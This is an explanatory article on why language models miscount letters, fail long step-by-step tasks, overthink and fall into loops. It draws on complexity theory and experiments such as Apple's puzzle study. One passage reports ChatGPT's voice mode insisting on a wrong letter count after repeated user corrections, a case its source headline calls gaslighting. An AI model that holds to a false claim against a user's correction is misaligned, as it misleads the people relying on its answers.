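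Models learn spelling during training, but they don't always use it. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) tested 16 open models on letter questions and found that they store information about a word's letters regardless of the question. A second signal, which depends on the question, forms late in the computation and is stronger in larger models. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), small models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families counted letters correctly about a third of the time, no better than random guessing. The Qwen and Gemma models answered "1" to almost every question.

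Leading models now count the r's in "strawberry" correctly but sometimes fail on similar questions. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) collected examples from November 2025 in which ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini failed on small variations, such as a misspelling with an extra r, and presents evidence that developers had trained recent models on the famous question. In April 2026, ChatGPT's official account announced that ChatGPT could finally count the r's in "strawberry", and users then made it fail with "cranberry" (TechRadar, 2026). These are isolated answers, many of them from people trying to trip the model up, so they don't show how often current models miscount. No published test seems to have put such questions repeatedly to the leading models of late 2026.

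Models sometimes miscount letters even after spelling out the word. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll*, Llama 4 Scout spelled out S-T-R-A-W-B-E-R-R-Y and still counted two r's. Landymore (2026), in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted*, describes a video in which ChatGPT's voice mode spelled out "seventeen" and kept saying that it has three e's, when it has four. Tokens that hide letters make such questions harder, but they can't cause a model to miscount letters it has just listed.

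### A fixed number of layers

A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, often thousands long, and passes these lists through a series of layers, usually dozens. In each layer, attention gives every token's list a weighted average of information from the tokens before it, and a small network then processes each list separately. The hardware can process all the tokens in a prompt at once, which makes training fast. But when one result depends on another, the model has to compute them in successive layers, and it has the same number of layers whether the prompt has ten words or ten thousand.

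*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) turned this observation into a theorem by comparing transformers with circuits made of threshold gates. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least k of its inputs are 1, for some fixed k. TC⁰ is the class of problems that these circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input length n. The theorem states that a transformer answering in a single pass can solve only problems in TC⁰, provided that its internal numbers have no more than about log n bits. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extended the result to much higher precision than any practical model uses.

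However, TC⁰ includes counting. A single threshold gate can check whether at least three of its inputs are r's, no matter how long the word is. TC⁰ also includes multiplying long numbers, so this theorem doesn't explain why the small models trained from scratch failed to learn multiplication.

### Keeping track of swaps

A shuffling game is a better example of what a single pass may be unable to do. Five numbered balls lie in a row, and someone repeatedly swaps the balls in two positions.

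| Positions swapped | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| None yet | 1 2 3 4 5 |
| 1 and 3 | 3 2 1 4 5 |
| 3 and 5 | 3 2 5 4 1 |
| 2 and 4 | 3 4 5 2 1 |

Ball 5 ends up in third place. A person would keep the current order in mind and update it after each swap, which takes one sequential step per swap.

David Barrington proved in the 1980s that this problem is as hard as any in a class called NC¹ when there are five or more objects. Most computer scientists believe that NC¹ contains problems outside TC⁰, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve the shuffling game at every length in a single pass. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal point out in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) that the same limit applies to tracking the values of variables in a program, or a chess position when each move is given only as a pair of squares.

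The important words are "at every length". Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained models on the shuffling game and found in them a quicker method than following one swap at a time. The first two swaps in the table, for example, combine into one rearrangement that moves the first ball to fifth place, the fifth to third and the third to first. A model can work this out without knowing where any ball is, so a single layer can combine all neighbouring pairs of swaps. The next layer combines the pairs into fours, the one after that combines the fours into eights, and ten such layers are enough for 1,024 swaps.

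*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proved a general version of this, in which the number of layers needs to grow only logarithmically with input length. A model with dozens of layers should therefore have more than enough for any shuffle a person would type into a chatbot.

Training may not find this method. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal trained transformers of different depths and found that longer sequences required more layers, even on a comparison task within TC⁰, for which the theorem sets no such requirement. Some of the models that Li, Guo and Andreas studied had learned a shortcut. These models first computed whether the total rearrangement was odd or even, which rules out half the possible orders, and then used a less reliable method to choose among the rest. Which method a model learned depended largely on chance. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) found that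 transformers learn mostly separate solutions for each sequence length, so learning to track eight swaps helps little with nine.

### What written steps add

A model that writes down the order after every swap no longer has to compute the whole shuffle in one pass. It reads the last order it wrote, applies one more swap and writes the result, much as in the table above. Each new token starts another pass through all the layers.

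*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how much this adds, depending on how much the model writes. The second row of the table includes a later improvement, described in the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026).

| Written steps for an input of length n | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
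| About log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to n | Any process with a fixed set of possible states, such as the shuffling game |
| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a time limited by a power of n |

For an input of a thousand tokens, log n is about ten. In theory, then, writing a few remarks before the answer adds little to what a transformer can compute, while writing one line per swap removes the obstacle. The proofs of what transformers can do assume an idealised form of attention and a slight change to the standard design, but the proofs of what they can't do need neither assumption.

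More recent papers make these results more exact. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) proved that an idealised transformer can solve more problems if it is allowed even slightly more written steps. According to *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026), multiplying two numbers, finding a median and checking whether a string contains an even number of ones all take a number of steps at least proportional to the input length. This result applies to transformers whose attention selects exactly one token at a time. Real models average over many tokens and may need fewer steps.

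These theorems prove that suitable settings of a model's internal numbers exist, but training may not find them. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) recounts an early experiment in which a model's accuracy at evaluating polynomials rose from 8.8 to only 20.1 percent when it wrote out its working. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), one of the few works to prove something about training itself, shows that rewarding only correct final answers can teach a transformer to reason step by step, but only with the right training data.

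### Counting among many different tokens

TC⁰ includes counting, but a circuit that counts can grow with the input, while a trained model has a fixed size. In *When Can Transformers Count to n?*, Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) asked how large a transformer has to be to count how often the last token of a sequence occurs in it. The answer depends on the number of different tokens, m, and the length of the list of numbers that represents each token, d.

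If d is at least m, every token can have its own place in the list, and one layer is enough to count exactly. With three tokens, a could be (1, 0, 0), b (0, 1, 0) and c (0, 0, 1). For the sequence a, a, b, c, attention computes the average (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), and multiplying by the length, 4, gives the counts 2, 1 and 1.

If m is larger than d, the tokens have to share places, and their counts interfere with each other. The model can instead attend only to copies of the token it is counting. Attention weights add up to one, so with c copies, each gets a weight of 1/c, and the model has to recover c from that fraction. This is easy for small counts, because 1/2 and 1/3 are far apart, but 1/500 and 1/501 differ by only 0.000004. Yehudai and colleagues proved that the network that converts the fraction into a count has to grow in proportion to the sequence length.

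They also proved a limit for models with any number of layers. For some sequence containing N copies of one token followed by a final token, the error is at least

N/2 − C / (m^(1/d) − 1)

where C depends on the number of layers and the size of the model's weights. The paper states that m^(1/d) approaches 1 as the vocabulary grows, but this is a slip. It approaches 1 as d grows, and that makes the bound weaker. For a model with 100,000 tokens and lists of 4,000 numbers, m^(1/d) − 1 is about 0.003. Even if C were only 1, the formula would give a negative number for any N below about 690, and a negative bound doesn't rule anything out. In a real model C would probably be far larger, because it multiplies from layer to layer.

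So the theorem sets no practical limit on counting letters in a word. A model also has plenty of room to represent each of the 26 letters separately. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) proves that transformers can express much more complicated counting conditions, such as whether the square of the number of a's exceeds the number of b's times the number of c's.

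Yehudai and colleagues' experiments agree with the theory for very small models. Transformers with lists of 16 to 64 numbers became less accurate as the vocabulary grew, and those with longer lists stayed accurate up to larger vocabularies. The team also asked four pretrained models with two to four billion parameters to give counts immediately. Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 became much worse as sequences got longer, while Qwen 2.5 and Phi 3.5, whose training included far more code, mathematics or synthetic logic exercises, did much better. Yehudai and colleagues attribute the remaining decline to the transformer design. But all four models are transformers, so the large differences between them must have other causes, likely including the training data. The team didn't test any leading model.

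### Long inputs that become indistinguishable

Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) showed in *Transformers need glasses!* that a transformer can be unable to distinguish two different inputs when they are very long. A model chooses its next token from the list of numbers at the last position, so that list has to contain everything the answer depends on. Suppose one prompt ends in 500 ones and another in 501. Attention averages over the tokens, and one more copy of the same token hardly changes the average. They proved that the two final lists become more alike as the inputs grow. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the lists eventually round to the same values, and the model can't respond differently to the two prompts.

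The proof covers sequences that are identical except that one has an extra copy of the last token, and it assumes that information about a token's position fades with distance. In Gemma 7B, the difference between the lists for two such strings of ones was close to the rounding limit at around 50 digits. Varying the digits delayed this, and in a copying task, adding a comma after every third digit kept the lists clearly apart. Because punctuation can push the limit back, it is most relevant to unusual inputs, such as long runs of one character.

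Barbero and colleagues also asked Gemini 1.5 for the last digit of long strings of ones ending in a zero. It began to answer "one" once the strings had about 300 digits. A hint that the digit might not be a one helped considerably, so the model could still access the zero, and the error did not come from two inputs becoming indistinguishable. In counting tasks, Gemini often answered 100 for a wide range of lengths, which looks more like an estimate than a count.

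### From theorems to everyday mistakes

*Faith and Fate* (2023), by Nouha Dziri and colleagues, did much to popularise the idea that transformers have a basic weakness in combining steps. Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations* gives its main results. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59 percent of the time and two four-digit numbers 4 percent of the time. After the team trained GPT-3 on 1.8 million multiplications, it did very well on problems similar to those in its training data but got only 2 percent right when multiplying a four-digit number by a three-digit one.

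These results were important evidence about the models of 2023, but they do little to show a limit on all transformers, because multiplication is in TC⁰ and a small transformer has since learned it with better training.

Binghui Peng and colleagues have proved limits on combining facts that don't rely on any unproved conjecture. For example, giving the birth date of Chopin's father requires finding out who the father was and then when he was born. They proved that for a model of any given size, some task of this type is too large to solve in one pass. Quanta rightly concludes that any given system will always have such tasks beyond its abilities, but this is also true of people and of laptops, which have limited memory. The proof doesn't show that a two-step question is too hard for a model with dozens of layers.

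The same objection applies to most of the mistakes in the earlier sections. Merrill and Sabharwal warned in 2022 that their theorem concerns large inputs and leaves open whether transformers can easily solve the same problems on small ones. A ten-letter word is a small input, and a model could memorise the letter counts of every common word. The car wash question takes one inference. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe relating these theorems to the behaviour of trained models as a central challenge for the field.

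The theory is more useful for predicting trouble when a model must answer immediately about a long chain of dependent changes, such as the final balances after hundreds of transfers between accounts. The model can avoid the limit on a single pass by writing out the balances or running a short program. It still has to copy the transfers into the program correctly, and Barbero and colleagues note that copying can go wrong. It also has to use the help available to it. According to an OpenAI employee quoted by Landymore, the voice mode that miscounted "seventeen" ran on an older model that could pass questions to a stronger one. It didn't do so, even after the user corrected it several times.

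## Experiments on long step-by-step working

In theory, writing down intermediate results lets a model solve problems that it can't solve in a single pass. But reasoning models often do what researchers call overthinking. They keep writing long after they have reached the answer, and the extra text sometimes replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

### Writing on after the answer

*TuringSpace* (November 2026) compared ten models on spatial puzzles. The weaker models barely matched their effort to the difficulty, writing almost as much on the easiest quarter of the puzzles as on the hardest quarter, while the stronger models wrote relatively more on the hardest. The total amount of reasoning didn't distinguish strong models from weak ones. Raising the effort setting helped only some of the four models that were tested at every setting.

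To measure how much of the reasoning is unnecessary, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, cut chains of thought short about every 256 tokens and had the model answer from what it had written so far. They used six open models, with 16 chains of thought per question and 16 answers at each stopping point. For each chain, they found the earliest point at which accuracy reached its highest level, and calculated:

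overthinking ratio = 1 − (tokens up to that point ÷ all reasoning tokens)

If accuracy first peaks after 3,000 tokens of an 8,000-token chain, the remaining 5,000 tokens make up 62.5 percent of the chain. This ratio averaged 64.3 percent, and accuracy at the end of the chain was 9 points below the peak.

| Questions | Reasoning after the peak | Accuracy lost by the end |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 78.8% | 1.8 points |
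| GPQA (advanced science, multiple choice) | 61.4% | 17.0 points |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 59.9% | 12.4 points |
| AIME (harder competition mathematics) | 57.2% | 4.9 points |

MATH500 is probably the easiest set for these models. The extra text there wasted a lot of computation but rarely cost a right answer.

The losses in the last column are probably too high. Each peak is the highest of about 30 measurements, each based on only 16 answers, so luck pushes the peak up. If a model had a constant 50 percent chance of being right, its highest measurement would be about 75 percent, and the method would report a loss of 25 points even though the model's accuracy hadn't changed. Most answers vary less than that, so the real distortion is smaller. The formula also gives a ratio of 100 percent to a question the model never gets right, because accuracy is already at its highest level, zero,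 before the first token.

*DyCon* (2026) used a simpler measure, the first step at which the right answer appears. This step typically came in the first third to half of the reasoning. The later steps aren't all waste, since someone who adds up a bill correctly and then checks it can't know beforehand that the check will find no mistake.

In *Know When to Stop* (2026), a small Nemotron model attempted each of 30 AIME problems 32 times, and its accuracy fell steadily as its answers got longer. The paper concludes that the extra computation is largely unproductive. However, hard problems tend to produce both long answers and wrong ones, so this pattern could appear even if the extra computation helped.

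Models sometimes use so many tokens on reasoning that they can't finish their answer. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) describes a guessing game in which Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, at high effort, spent 30,000 to 61,000 tokens reasoning in a single call and reached its 64,000-token limit before finishing its reply. Raising the limit didn't help, because the reasoning grew to fill it. At medium effort, the same model beat two others running at high effort. The paper presents this as evidence against the idea that more reasoning is better, but a comparison between different models can't show whether more reasoning helps.

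*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) summarises several explanations for overthinking. One is that every additional step brings another chance of error, so accuracy first rises with length and then falls. Models may also return to ideas they have already explored, as DeepSeek-R1 tends to do. In 2025, Wang and colleagues found the opposite fault, underthinking, in which a model abandons lines of reasoning too early, so even a very long chain of thought can fail to follow any one idea far enough. Wrong answers used 225 percent more tokens than correct ones and switched approach 418 percent more often.

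### Apple's four puzzles

Apple published the best-known experiment on long reasoning in June 2025. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) tested models on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules.

| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks to another peg, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 moves |
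| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers along a line with one empty space | (n + 1)² − 1 moves |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents across, never leaving an actor with a rival agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 crossings for n = 3 |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of n blocks | Depends on the arrangement |

The main experiments compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 with its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. Each model made 25 attempts at each size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A simulator checked every move.

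On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, the accuracy of both kinds fell to about zero.

Claude's written reasoning also changed with puzzle size. On small puzzles, it often found the right solution early, then kept exploring wrong ones. On medium-sized puzzles, it usually reached the right solution late, after several wrong attempts. On large puzzles, it never found the right solution and often stuck with an early mistake.

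The reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles grew, until the puzzles approached the size at which the models started to fail. Beyond that point the models wrote less, although most had plenty of tokens left. This drop was sharpest in OpenAI's o3-mini. The models also failed at about the same sizes when the prompt included a complete solution method for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping, which they only had to carry out.

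Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current models may face fundamental barriers to general reasoning. Many people went further and took the results as proof that language models don't reason at all.

### What the critics got right

Lawsen (2025) replied the same month with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by Claude Opus. One objection was that the longest Hanoi solutions exceed the limit of 64,000 tokens. At about 10 tokens per move, the 4,095 moves for 12 disks take about 41,000 tokens, but 13 disks take about 82,000. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed all Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks.

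But the models started failing at seven or eight disks. An eight-disk solution has 255 moves, which take only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges that the failures begin well below the limit, and suggests that the models cut their answers short before reaching it. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early could explain an unfinished list but not an illegal move, and the models' first mistake typically came around move 40 with eight disks and within the first 100 or so moves with ten.

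*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the length of each reply explained the failures by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. The model still ran into trouble at around eight disks. This suggests that reply length was not the whole problem, though there were only ten trials per size.

Lawsen's objection to River Crossing is much stronger. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, but Shojaee and colleagues counted these cases as failures in their original paper. They now use only puzzles with fewer than six pairs, and they point out that most models already failed with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 crossings.

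When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable versions of River Crossing, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved it with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three. This is probably because a boat for four allows a simple routine in which two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back. Each actor stays with their agent throughout, and repeating the routine takes 100 pairs across in 197 crossings. A boat for three can't carry two pairs, so the solver has to split pairs up and plan ahead. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of how hard a puzzle is.

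Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Their accuracy was very high and they used under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen notes that there were too few trials for firm statistics. Shojaee and colleagues reply that standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so writing one reveals little about a model's ability to reason through the steps. Both points are reasonable. Asking for a program is a sensible way to get the list of moves, but it doesn't explain why a model that can write the program makes an illegal move when it works through the same method step by step.

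The Apple study still shows that reasoning models of early 2025 made mistakes when carrying out long but simple procedures, even when they were given the method and had space left to write. This is a much narrower finding than a general barrier to reasoning.

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, April 2026) is the closest thing to a rerun on newer models. Utsho and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles. They again report that accuracy drops sharply, often by more than 50 percent, beyond a size that varies by puzzle, and that longer reasoning does not reliably help. Nobody appears to have published such a test of GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, so the puzzle size at which today's best models fail is unknown.

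### How small errors add up

A sudden collapse doesn't require any special limit on reasoning. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and never corrects a mistake. Its chance of completing n steps is pⁿ, so the length at which success falls to 50 percent is:

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

If errors are independent, a model with 99 percent accuracy per step has a 50 percent chance of completing about 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.9 percent accuracy it has the same chance of completing 693 steps, and at 99.99 percent, 6,931. Each increase in accuracy is less than one percentage point but lets the model complete a task about ten times as long.

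In Tower of Hanoi, each additional disk roughly doubles the number of moves:

| Disks | Moves | Success at 99% per move | Success at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0% | 2% |

Both columns look like a collapse when plotted against the number of disks, although the model is equally good at every move. Utsho and colleagues argue that genuine reasoning should get worse gradually and that an abrupt fall indicates superficial pattern matching. But they also give the formula behind this table, under which a constant small error rate produces an abrupt fall. We therefore can't tell from the shape of the curve whether the model is matching patterns superficially or reasoning with a constant small error rate.

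A constant error rate doesn't fit all of Apple's results, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved five disks, which takes 31 correct moves. If it succeeded 95 percent of the time and its error rate stayed the same, it would get past move 40 of a larger puzzle without a mistake about 94 percent of the time. But the models' first mistake with eight disks typically came around move 40, so something about the larger puzzles made early errors more likely.

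Random sampling doesn't explain these failures. When Shojaee and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, it never solved the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi, but with sampling it succeeded in 18.2 percent of attempts. The move to which the model gave the highest probability must sometimes have been wrong.

### Carrying out a plan that someone else supplies

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested models on a task that requires no planning. They gave models a dictionary that assigns a number to each five-letter word in it, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. If the words are "apple" (12), "chair" (−40) and "river" (7), the correct replies are 12, −28 and −21.

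Nearly all the tested models got the first turn right almost every time. But without written working, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 percent chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. Its accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on, which wouldn't happen if it were just accumulating errors at a constant rate.

The decline could have come from the growing length of the conversation or from the mistakes in it. To separate these two causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier replies so that a chosen share of them were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model correctly added the new number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

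Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were still almost perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no mistakes. The more errors the experimenters inserted into the history, the more new errors the models made. Smaller models became less accurate both as the history grew longer and as it contained more errors. Sinha and colleagues call the effect of past mistakes self-conditioning. A likely explanation is that models learn in training to continue a text in keeping with what came before, and a text full of mistakes naturally continues with more mistakes.

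Telling models to recheck their earlier totals didn't fully solve the problem, and the rechecking used up space in the context window and introduced further errors. Deleting old turns worked better. The model can do without them here because the latest total contains everything it needs, but many real tasks depend on older information.

Earlier mistakes didn't make Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on more likely to make new ones, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The models worked out each turn without referring back to their old answers. However, the program deleted the chain of thought after each turn, so this experiment didn't test whether an early mistake makes later ones more likely within one long chain of thought, which is the situation in the Apple puzzles.

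Reasoning also greatly increased the number of additions a model could do in one reply. Without written working, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't manage more than six. These are the longest lists that four reasoning models could add up with at least 80 percent accuracy, with the error rate per step that each length implies if errors are independent and the model never corrects them:

| Model | Steps | Implied errors |
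|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

On a test of single additions, GPT-5 would score 99.99 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 99.8 percent, a difference hardly anyone would notice. These models are more than a year old, and the newest ones can probably go much further.

### A million moves without a mistake

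If errors build up because a model works through a long text without outside checks, short tasks with frequent checks should prevent them. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested this with GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning, on Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call gave the model only the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model had to return the next move and the resulting position.

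A program repeated each call until one answer had three more votes than any other. If a single answer is right with probability p, and all wrong answers agree with each other (the worst case), the chance that the right move wins by k votes is:

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.999 and k = 3, the vote picks a wrong move about once in a billion moves. The chance of solving the whole puzzle is then 99.9 percent, compared with practically zero without voting. In the actual run, every move was correct.

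The formula assumes that errors are independent, which was only roughly true. Some steps were much harder than others, and one took 18 rounds of voting. The team therefore had the program discard any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, and ask again. Long answers to such a simple question usually meant that the model had become confused, and beyond about 700 tokens the error rate jumped from around one in a thousand to about one in ten.

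The error rate per move also stayed about the same as the number of disks increased, so individual moves are probably no harder in a large puzzle. The early mistakes in Apple's study more likely came from having to track the position over one long answer.

This method depends on a lot of human preparation. The team supplied the strategy and divided the task into steps, and the program could compare answers because each step has one correct move. It also took more than three million calls to produce a list that a few lines of ordinary code could print. Many real tasks have no obvious division into steps, and a wrong division would affect every later step.

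### Longer reasoning and less consistent mistakes

Voting works only if a model's wrong answers vary. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, measured how much they do. Statisticians divide average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the truth, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. If the right answer is 10, a model that always answers 12 has a bias² of 4 and no variance. One that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half has no bias and a variance of 4. Both have the same average error, but averaging many answers reduces the error only for the second. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second. For multiple-choice questions, they used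 an equivalent measure based on probabilities.

They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 answers per question. On science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, the models made less consistent errors when they reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions lead to longer reasoning, so difficulty could explain this. To control for difficulty, the team compared the longer half of a model's answers to each science question with the shorter half. The longer answers were much less consistent in their errors but about equally accurate. This suggests that much of the fall in accuracy in *Know When to Stop* could be due to harder problems rather than length.

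Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and tended to become less so on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. However, their tasks had clear right answers, and they acknowledge that consistent errors could dominate if developers train a model toward a badly specified goal.

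Combining several answers reduced the inconsistency as expected, with variance falling in inverse proportion to the number of answers. Combining answers is harder for an agent because it often can't undo an action and try again.

The experiment doesn't show that long reasoning causes inconsistent answers, because the models decided how much to write and may write more when an attempt has already gone wrong. When the experimenters raised the reasoning budget themselves, accuracy improved, and inconsistency fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

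## Why a model repeats the same text

A long answer that has stopped making progress sometimes turns into a text loop. Language models fell into such loops years before they wrote chains of thought. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2020), Ari Holtzman and colleagues showed that models such as GPT-2 wrote dull, repetitive text when software always favoured the most probable continuation. They proposed top-p sampling, which draws each token at random from the smallest group of likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold p, such as 90 percent. This allows some variety but rules out very unlikely tokens.

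*What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) describes two kinds of explanation for these loops. One is that models repeat themselves because their training text is repetitive. The other is that circuits in the trained network copy earlier text. Both could be true, since training on repetitive text might cause a network to develop copying circuits. Loops became less common as developers improved their training data and built larger models, but returned with reasoning models.

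### How often reasoning models loop

In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave nine open reasoning models the 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests. Each model wrote 20 answers per problem at each of six temperatures, with a limit of 30,000 tokens. An answer counted as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens appeared in it at least 20 times.

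The result depends heavily on this rule. The table shows the share of greedy answers that count as loops under the main rule and under a looser one:

| Model | 30 tokens, 20 times | 10 tokens, 10 times |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% | 89% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% | 74% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% | 64% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% | 84% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% | 72% |
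| QwQ-32B | 4% | 49% |

Pipis and colleagues read answers that only the looser rule had flagged and found that nearly all were false alarms, such as a solution that kept using the same algebraic expression. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) similarly reports that 46 percent of another model's answers contained a repeated sequence of eight tokens, but only 4 to 6 percent were loops by a stricter standard. Loop rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

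The developers of the two OpenThinker3 models trained them on answers written by a "teacher" model, QwQ-32B. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would also loop in about 4 percent of its answers, but the smaller student looped in 30 percent. Pipis and colleagues conclude that a key cause of loops is errors in learning, meaning differences between the probabilities in the training text and those the student learns.

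Harder problems also caused more loops. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51 percent of its greedy answers to the 20 hardest problems and 13 percent of those to the 20 easiest. Greedy decoding gives nearly the same answer every time, so the 20 attempts at each problem add little information, and the percentages amount to loops on about ten of the hardest problems and about three of the easiest. Still, most of the other models showed the same pattern. Hard problems also lead to longer answers, which leave more room for a loop to start.

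The exceptions were Microsoft's two Phi-4 reasoning models, which looped more on easy problems. They often presented the answer and then endlessly repeated sentences about producing it in plain text. They had to solve a problem before entering this loop, so it happened more often on easy ones.

### When the useful step is hard to recognise

At many points in a chain of thought, a model can take either a productive new step or an easy one, such as restating the question. Suppose the productive step follows 70 percent of the time in the training text and the easy one 30 percent. A model that learned these probabilities exactly would always take the productive step under greedy decoding.

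But the right productive step differs from problem to problem. Suppose the model can't tell it apart from four other steps, each of which would be right in some other problem. Let q₀ be the probability the model gives to the easy step and q₁ to q₅ the probabilities it gives to the five productive ones. If all five are equally common in the training text, training tries to make this quantity as small as possible:

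−0.3 × log q₀ − 0.7 × (log q₁ + log q₂ + log q₃ + log q₄ + log q₅) / 5

Giving nearly all the probability to one productive step would produce a very high loss, because the model would be wrong in four cases out of five and the logarithm of a number close to zero is hugely negative. The model minimizes its loss by spreading the 0.7 evenly over the five productive steps. Each then gets 0.14 and the easy step keeps its 0.3, so greedy decoding picks the easy step. With only two indistinguishable productive steps, each would get 0.35 and greedy decoding would pick one of them, but with three or more it picks the easy step.

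If the easy step leads back to the same point, the model may choose it again and again. But a transformer can read everything it has written, so it could in principle learn to do something different the second time. To test this, Pipis and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on a maze called a star graph. The start leads to a hub with five separate branches, and the goal is at the end of one of them. The model receives a scrambled list of all the links, along with the names of the start and the goal, and must write out a walk from start to goal.

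In the training examples, each step moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3. Nearly every point has only one link leading onwards, so the model can look up the next step in the list. At the hub, it has to work out which of the five branches ends at the goal. Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan showed in 2024 that transformers trained in the usual way fail to learn to choose the right branch.

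The model with 85 million parameters behaved as the calculation predicts. Under greedy decoding it kept moving between the start and the hub, and it reached the goal in only 5.5 percent of mazes, compared with 20 percent for picking a branch at random. When the branches were two steps long instead of four, the model learned to choose correctly and the loops disappeared. The loops returned when Pipis and colleagues gave this easier maze to smaller models. A one-layer model went back from the hub to the start 53 times per maze on average and a two-layer model about 10 times, while the twelve-layer model never did. This may be why small models loop more than large ones trained on the same data.

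Something similar happened in a real chain of thought when OpenThinker3-1.5B tried an AIME problem. Twelve letters are grouped into pairs, each pair is written in alphabetical order, and the task is to find the probability that the last of the resulting words contains a G. The model correctly counted the possible pairings, then repeated that a word is its two letters in order until it ran out of tokens. Pipis and colleagues cut the text off where the final loop began and had both this student model and its teacher continue it 50 times each at temperature 0.7. GPT-5 graded the continuations and found a key insight in 34 of the teacher's and one of the student's.

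### Why a higher temperature helps only partly

Raising the temperature makes the model less likely to pick the easy step. The table applies the temperature formula to the example's probabilities, which are 0.3 for going back and 0.14 for each of five branches.

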